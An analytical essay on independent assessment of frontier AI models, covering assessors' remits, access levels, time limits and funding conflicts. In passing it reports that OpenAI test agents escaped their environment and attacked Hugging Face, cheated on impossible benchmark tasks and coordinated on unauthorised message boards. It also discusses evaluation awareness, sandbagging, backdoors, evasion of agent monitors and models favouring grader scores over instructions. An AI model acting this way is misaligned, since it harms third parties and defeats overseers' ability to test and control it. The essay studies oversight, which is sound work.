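- **Dropping ProtocolQA.** This test of finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols covers real laboratory work imperfectly, and a reviewer suggested removing it from the criteria for High. OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
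- **Combining open and closed models.** A reviewer suggested a comparison that would treat closed models' refusals as failures, to help show whether an open model could fill the gaps. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real misuse.

OpenAI gives a reasonable answer to the last suggestion, but it also concedes a limitation. Someone might use a closed model for most of a dangerous project and an open one for the steps the closed model refuses. Tests made mostly of harmless tasks cannot measure how much an open model would help that person.

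The dispute over ProtocolQA mattered because, as METR pointed out, o3 had already beaten expert baselines on the other three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. Without ProtocolQA, models at o3's level would have looked closer to High. After the review, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, on which every model also scored below the expert standard, so the finding that models lag behind experts in the laboratory no longer rests on a single test.

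The card gives no reasons for eight of the 11 rejected recommendations. METR reports that OpenAI explained its decisions to METR privately, so the reviewers know more than the public about what the study left out.

### Why let the developer choose

A developer knows where its model is likely to be dangerous. OpenAI had learned from earlier work that web browsing substantially improves results on biology tests, so its researchers trained gpt-oss to browse better. Outsiders without that earlier work might have spent their time on techniques OpenAI already knew were useless.

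Narrow questions also tend to get answers. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA and reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance and that OpenAI reran every model on a corrected one. METR also asked for training data closer to the test, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find. These changes improved the study in ways that a general opinion on whether gpt-oss was safe would not have.

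The deadline also has a practical justification, since advice that arrives after the weights are public can't affect their release. But the developer chooses the release date too. OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology by how much a model helps novices, so the most direct test would be to give novices the model and see what they can do in a laboratory. Researchers could hardly recruit people, run such a trial and analyse it in 14 business days. A short deadline therefore favours automated question sets, which measure the danger indirectly.

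These arguments support giving the developer a large part in choosing the questions, but they don't require it to make the final decision. OpenAI itself values outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects. If the developer overlooks a risk and also sets the assessor's questions, the assessor may have no chance to point out the omission. The developer could instead share what it knows and propose a list of questions, and the assessor could add some of its own.

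### Terms for an investigation after the fact

The same problem arises when a developer invites outsiders to find out what went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate, and they were not paid.

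Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for public use?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
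6. Did they collaborate with one another?
7. Did the benchmark they were working on, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators therefore knew of related events before and after this period that they could not examine.

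The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier proposal: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

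The question about training is probably the most important one missing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such inquiries to centre on what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreed list covered the agents' reasoning and one possible cause, the benchmark, but not the training. The investigators found that the benchmark had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so agents looked for ways to cheat. A researcher also told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they acted on each other's requests, but following this up was out of scope. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the training played a larger part than the benchmark.

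OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work, so their analysis should not be read as confirming the company's account.

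The arrangement had strengths. OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, which is why the omissions are public. It invited them back twice when their first visit left gaps in the data, and they answered all seven questions, though they called their answers preliminary. Wijk and colleagues considered it very valuable to involve outsiders while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. A wider remit might have delayed the report or made the answers shallower, which could justify a shorter list of questions. But it doesn't explain why the list included the benchmark and left out the training.

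### Assessing the developer's own claims

Less than a month later, OpenAI published a broader agenda for outside assessors, with four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). OpenAI wants assessors to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. These cover training, testing and internal use as well as public release. Assessors would judge whether the evidence holds up and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case.

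Assessors would also ask whether OpenAI's training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions, which comes close to the question missing from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI also wants assessors to try to defeat its safeguards and to test, under realistic conditions, how agents interact with the controls meant to contain them.

Two of the first projects, both announced in November 2026, have narrower remits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can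 elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

Both projects are mainly about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors working inside a developer also cover, at least, how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally and what security controls and permissions apply to them. Apollo's work on detectable reasoning touches on monitoring, but a good result from either project would not show that OpenAI's internal permissions are sound.

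Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's safety claims, which assessors would try to verify or disprove. For gpt-oss, the claim would be that the model stays below High in biology and cybersecurity even after determined fine-tuning. An assessor could try to disprove it by training the model harder than OpenAI did. This is more demanding than suggesting improvements to the developer's tests, and a failed attempt to disprove the claim is better evidence for it than a favourable review.

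However, the developer still writes the claims. OpenAI made no claim about how fine-tuning might adapt gpt-oss for extremist propaganda, so an assessor who only checked its claims would not have examined that risk. Constantin reports that under OpenAI's new definition, each safety claim should state the risks it addresses, when it holds and what it assumes. This helps because an assessor can compare the stated risks with the harms the model might plausibly cause and report what is missing, if the agreement allows it.

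OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments should disclose: the system tested, the tools it had, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. It would also help readers to know which questions the assessor wanted to ask but the developer ruled out.

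## What assessors may see, and for how long

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000. An assessor with time for 300 runs has a 74 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an assessor with time for 3,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance. Either assessor could truthfully report finding no dangerous behaviour.

The two reports deserve very different weight. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous and a study wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones. If every dangerous model misbehaves in one run per 1,000, a clean result from the short study lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30 per cent to 26 per cent, while one from the long study lowers it to about 2 per cent.

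Extra runs don't help if the model behaves well only during tests. Apollo Research calls the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless until its developer deploys it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a measurement in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested 2 per cent of the time early in one stage of training and over 20 per cent later. An assessor who sees only a model's answers will struggle to tell whether it would behave the same way in real use.

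### What each kind of access can rule out

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the assessor sends queries and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or the ability to train it on the assessor's own data. White-box access gives a full view of those workings and more control over training. The developer can also share documents and let the assessor talk to staff.

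| Access | What a clean result makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model as customers will get it | Easy misuse with the safeguards on | What the model can do once someone gets past the safeguards |
| A version without refusals or filters | A low score caused by refusals | Abilities that further training would bring out |
| Written reasoning | Deliberate underperformance that shows in the reasoning | Anything the model doesn't write down |
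| Fine-tuning | Harmful abilities that modest retraining would bring out | Results of better data or more computing power |
| Weights and internal activity | Hidden behaviour that queries miss | Anything current analysis tools can't detect |
| Documents and staff | Errors in the developer's methods, or contrary results it hasn't published | Problems the developer doesn't know about or doesn't reveal |

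According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives assessors models in the form it intends to release, and gives them more access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, assessors in biology and cybersecurity tested versions with and without safeguards. Several other organisations could read the model's reasoning, which helped them look for "sandbagging", where a model hides what it can do.

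Deeper access can also save time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. An assessor who can see these probabilities may be able to calculate how likely a particular response is without ever producing it, while one who can see only the output has to wait for a one-in-1,000 response to turn up. The calculation works best when the assessor already knows what dangerous response to look for.

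Some problems are hard to find from the outside, however long the assessor has. Charnock and colleagues give the example of backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Querying the model is an unreliable way to find them, even if the assessor has the full training data, because nobody can try every possible input. Most of the evidence for white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside assessors trying these methods on a closed model.

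Assessors can learn of problems from documents and staff that they could not find by querying a model. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shown METR five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and had answered more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR had also interviewed key employees.

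A developer can share much less than this and still say that it informed the assessor. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The statement was useful, but METR had to trust that it was true.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. At the first, assessors can query the model, including versions that don't refuse requests, and see its written reasoning and basic information about it. The second adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. The third adds white-box access and full internal test reports. They consider the first level the minimum under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, but they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. They think developers could already provide the second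 level.

### Days or weeks

The code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues found that actual periods ranged from no access before release, through less than a week, to about 20 business days. No company appeared to have given outsiders longer.

The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its latest models to days. That year, Anthropic gave outside assessors about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and gave Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

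In one to three weeks, an assessor can run existing tests and try familiar ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues say there is usually no time to design a new test, build tools suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. A clean result from such a study mainly shows that the model has no obvious problem. Short studies can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since the assessor has less time to check a surprising result.

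The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may still be changing the model. After 20 business days, the version the assessor studied could differ substantially from the one the developer releases. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had given outside assessors of o3 both early versions and the final launch candidates. This is a sensible solution if the assessor has time to repeat the important tests on the final version.

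Assessors with few staff and little computing power can also do less in the time they have. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, and spent about $400,000 on AI models to help. Those models were often unreliable, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and the investigators could not query the model behind the attack.

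### When the weights will be public

If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, an assessor given a version without refusals has more access than any customer will have. But if the weights are released, the public will soon have more access than that assessor, because anyone who downloads the model gets white-box access with no deadline. A study of an open-weight model based only on queries therefore tests a weaker attack than the public will be able to carry out.

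The outside reviewers of gpt-oss did no fine-tuning of their own. OpenAI explained that few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for worst-case training, so outsiders working independently would probably not have found the worst case.

That is a good reason for OpenAI to run the most demanding experiments, but outsiders could still have tried others. A less well-equipped attacker might choose different data or find a cheaper method that OpenAI overlooked. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have previously let outsiders fine-tune models on data the outsiders supplied, and that this can be done while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI could have run some training jobs on data the reviewers chose. Outsiders could train gpt-oss however they liked once it was public, but by then their results could not affect its release.

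Staged release gives outsiders more time, but with a different model or a different form of access. Anyone could retrain the August 2019 version of GPT-2, and a dangerous result would have been a strong warning about the larger version. Finding no danger would have been weaker evidence about the larger version, since abilities can grow with size. Finding no danger in a larger model is usually better evidence about a smaller one, which supports OpenAI's decision to concentrate on the larger gpt-oss model.

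A developer might also offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. It would then learn how people use the model with safeguards and monitoring in place, but much less about what they would do after removing the safeguards on their own machines.

Developers often limit assessors' access for fear that the model will leak. That reason is weaker when they intend to publish the weights anyway, but it still has some force, because the developer needs to be able to keep the model private if a study finds it too dangerous to release. Having assessors fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers would keep that possible.

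### Working inside the developer

Embedded assessments let outsiders examine the model and the company well before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, which assessors can't judge by querying the model.

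METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring AI agents. The staff member found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, including one that METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. One person with the right access achieved a good deal in three weeks, although the work covered only a small part of the company's safeguards.

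In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside assessors "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors who can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR internal access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what assessors and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms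 as Anthropic's risk assessment team.

OpenAI announced narrower pilots with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce has published its own.

| Assessor | What it may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | The team has six people |
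| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones, with related training data and monitoring records | Free discussion only with approved employees |
| METR, at OpenAI | Partly trained versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
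| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR will study OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, so it can follow up a suspicious result without negotiating a new question. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

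Goodfire's project is less like an outside check. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The project could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much evidence about them, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

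### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

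Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

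Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him in October. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

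OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, a point Anthropic had made in September, but that doesn't explain why the terms are so much narrower than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which are voluntary, but concludes that they don't meet the commitment. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be a good test of whether OpenAI means the pilots as a first step.

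The approved list is probably the most damaging limit. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a problem could have the most important evidence, but may not want OpenAI to know they spoke to an assessor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends instead that assessors get whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too, although its terms are broader. Before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Better access doesn't remove either problem. Six people can examine only a small part of what a large AI company does, and they may hesitate to use up goodwill they depend on.

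Discussing the METR team, Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report and now head of policy at Hugging Face, made the more general point that assessors also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes, which cites TechCrunch. Tests are difficult to repeat when the evidence exists only on a company's internal systems.

### Reasons for limits

Developers have real secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor with access to output probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design. Assessors who work inside a company can overhear things unrelated to their assessment. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could carry useful knowledge from one to the other without meaning to.

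Attackers can also target assessors. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a developer would still have reason to worry about giving such an organisation remote access to an unreleased model.

Embedded assessment can reduce this risk, because assessors use the developer's equipment and don't need to take sensitive files away. The developer can log their activity, check what leaves the building, and restrict where they work next. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes similar "cool off" periods.

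These measures weaken the case for tight limits on what assessors can see, but they don't remove it. A company could reasonably withhold some Slack channels, because they may mix safety discussions with personal information and business plans. It is harder to justify withholding every channel from people who have passed security checks and signed confidentiality agreements.

Supporting an assessment also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that much of this work resembles what a company already does for new employees, and that assessments may burden assessors more than developers because so few organisations can do them. Staff working inside one developer can't test another company's model at the same time.

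### First results

OpenAI's pilots had produced no published findings by early December 2026. Transluce's was only just beginning, and Apollo Research's still had months to run.

The nearest thing to a first result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. METR describes the assessment as "high-access". It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and NPR reports that it raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

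Even with this access, METR could not settle the question. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

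## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Two honest assessors can test the same model and disagree. One may dismiss an answer about a virus as textbook knowledge, while the other counts it as help with a weapon. A developer that knows which assessor is more lenient can get a more favorable result by hiring that one.

In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a study clears 90 per cent of the safe models and 40 per cent of the dangerous ones. Suppose half of the assessors are strict and clear 20 per cent of dangerous models, and half are lenient and clear 60 per cent, which gives the average of 40 per cent. If developers get their assessors at random, 16 per cent of the cleared models are dangerous. If every developer picks a lenient assessor, the figure rises to 22 per cent, even though all the assessors report what they believe.

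Repeat business makes this worse. Lenient assessors get hired again and can take on staff, while strict ones run short of work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who suggest that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try.

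An assessor that takes no money from a developer may still fear losing access to its models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that developers might admit only favoured auditors, who would be less likely to expose embarrassing failures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work which found that researchers who rely on a company's computers and models feel pressure from that dependence even if nobody censors them.

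An assessor's other contracts with the developer can matter more than its fee for the study. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They also point to conflicts of interest among an assessor's staff. Many people with the right skills have worked for AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work for one later.

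### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these pressures matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

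Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 of these plants and randomly placed about half of them under a different system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was usually less than a proper audit cost.
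3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits wrongly reported a reading as below the legal limit, often only just below it. The figures were worse for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when 59 per cent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

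The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore can't be explained by honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

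The old system had strict rules, but they were not enough while the plant chose and paid its auditor. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. For example, a plant can add a bribe to a higher fee, and spot checks achieve little if auditors still get hired because they are known to be lenient. They did find some evidence outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

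### Sponsored drug studies

Some evidence comes from drug research, where assessors are better trained and more closely scrutinised than in AI. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. These figures are relative, so if 60 per cent of independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 per cent of sponsored ones would.

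On the usual measures of quality, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments fairly, and better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks could not explain the bias. The sponsored studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that matched their own results.

The review compared existing studies, so it can't prove that the money caused the difference. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work, but that doesn't easily explain the results of trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of such trials sponsored by a drug company. Rival companies tested the same drugs against each other and each tended to get results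 that favoured its own, so the results can't all be a fair guide to which drug is best. A sponsor can produce such results without anyone falsifying data, by choosing the rival drug's dose, the patients or the measure of success.

### What carries over to AI

In the Gujarat trial, the same firms behaved differently under different rules, which suggests that an assessor's good character is a poor substitute for sound terms of engagement. The drug studies suggest that readers can't rely on a report's methods to reveal bias towards the sponsor. A commissioned study of an AI model could be done carefully and honestly and still favour the developer through its choice of comparison.

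The effect probably isn't the same size for AI assessors as it was for auditors in Gujarat. Audits there sold for so little that some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. There is no comparable evidence of AI assessors inventing results, and many of them are nonprofits whose influence depends on a reputation for rigour.

Pollution is also easier to check, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Assessors can similarly recheck an automated test if the developer keeps the model version and settings fixed. But no instrument can measure whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, and two experts may disagree even with the same evidence. A bonus for accuracy would therefore be hard to calculate, and might push assessors towards what their colleagues already think.

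Assigning assessors by lot also works better when there are many with similar skills. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, and they were similar enough to be interchangeable. OpenAI chose four organisations with different specialities for its 2026 pilots. METR and SecureBio have worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Drawing lots among so few specialists would often give a biology question to a team that studies deception.

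Finally, polluters in Gujarat knew that the regulator could fine them or close their plants, but giving the regulator better information did not always change their behaviour. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate part of the experiment, in which retired officials roughly doubled the number of inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty. An independent assessor of an AI model may have just as little effect if nothing happens to a developer that ignores a bad report.

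### What OpenAI's assessors receive

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by covering the cost of using its models. It says that payment never depends on the results, and that some assessors decline it. It says it pays because the field needs stable funding. That reason is sensible, because if nobody paid assessors, only organisations with rich donors could do the work.

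Guaranteeing the fee whatever the result removes the most direct incentive to report what the developer wants. Plants in Gujarat could agree on a report's contents before paying for it, and OpenAI's rule would forbid that. But the rule can't guarantee the next contract, so an assessor that gets half its income from one developer still has to worry about being hired again next year, even if this year's fee is safe.

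Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and a temporary workspace. This is a fairly weak financial tie, because the computing power is useful only for the study and Transluce keeps none of it. But OpenAI still controls something Transluce needs. When Adan and colleagues classified who controls an evaluation's resources, they counted a charitable grant as the assessor's own but credits from a provider as only partly the assessor's, because the provider can withdraw them.

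The alternative is expensive. The Hugging Face investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models, which few nonprofits could afford for every study. A donor could cover such bills, but the developer would still control the machines if the study had to run inside its systems.

OpenAI has the right to approve Transluce's staff, so it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns when outsiders will see unreleased models. The same screening could also exclude a researcher who has criticised the company, and the public might never find out. Assessors could reduce that risk by publishing how many of the people they proposed were rejected, and why.

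OpenAI chose Apollo Research again even after one of their joint projects produced an awkward finding for the company. The two had worked together several times before Apollo's pilot. Apollo says the project showed that, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured whatever would score well with the system grading them over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. This is only one case, though, and outsiders cannot tell whether other assessors softened their findings or were not invited back.

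### Goodfire and Accenture

Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the interpretability company in its pilots, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired. Turning down that much money suggests some independence. But OpenAI could still make another offer or become a major customer, so Goodfire's owners have reason to want OpenAI's good opinion.

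Goodfire's conflict of interest matters less while it is mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, because a company can do that work well while hoping for more business. The conflict would become serious if OpenAI cited Goodfire's involvement as independent evidence that a model was safe to release.

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither exists yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

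Accenture is also one of Anthropic's most important commercial partners. Stanciuc reports that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under an agreement announced in December 2025, Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants to help clients adopt Anthropic's Claude models, as Constellation Research reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic said the two companies planned to serve banks, health companies and government agencies.

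Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's evaluation fees as a small nonprofit might. The bigger conflict is that Accenture makes money by installing Claude for its clients, so its evaluators would hurt their own company's sales if they found Claude unsafe. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron, but its other work was for Enron itself, while much of Accenture's is for third parties who may be relying on the evaluation.

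A month later Anthropic set out what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet those conditions, but they don't rule out a firm that would lose money if the developer's product got a bad review.

Some arguments support Anthropic. Accenture can supply far more staff than the existing nonprofits, and it knows how large organisations actually use AI. It also made a similar commercial deal with OpenAI, so it has less reason to favour Anthropic over its main rival. But it still isn't neutral about AI in general, because it profits from both companies' products. Accenture's evaluation would be most believable where customers and evaluators want the same thing, such as on whether the model is reliable at work, and least believable on whether Anthropic should delay a release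 that Accenture's clients are waiting for.

### FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The research group Epoch AI published it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent.

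Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark until around the time o3 was announced, when it revised its paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about the funding. In January 2025, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, drew attention to the omission. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

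OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, to check the results. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it. OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version of o3 with more computing power, and a different selection of problems, so Epoch's result isn't good evidence of cheating.

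FrontierMath measures ability, not danger, but a risk study could go wrong in the same way. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed any of the problems. The harm was that people who read the December announcement could easily mistake FrontierMath for an independent test, and those who might have objected to the arrangement didn't know about it. Epoch could have avoided most of this harm by refusing any contract that kept its funder secret.

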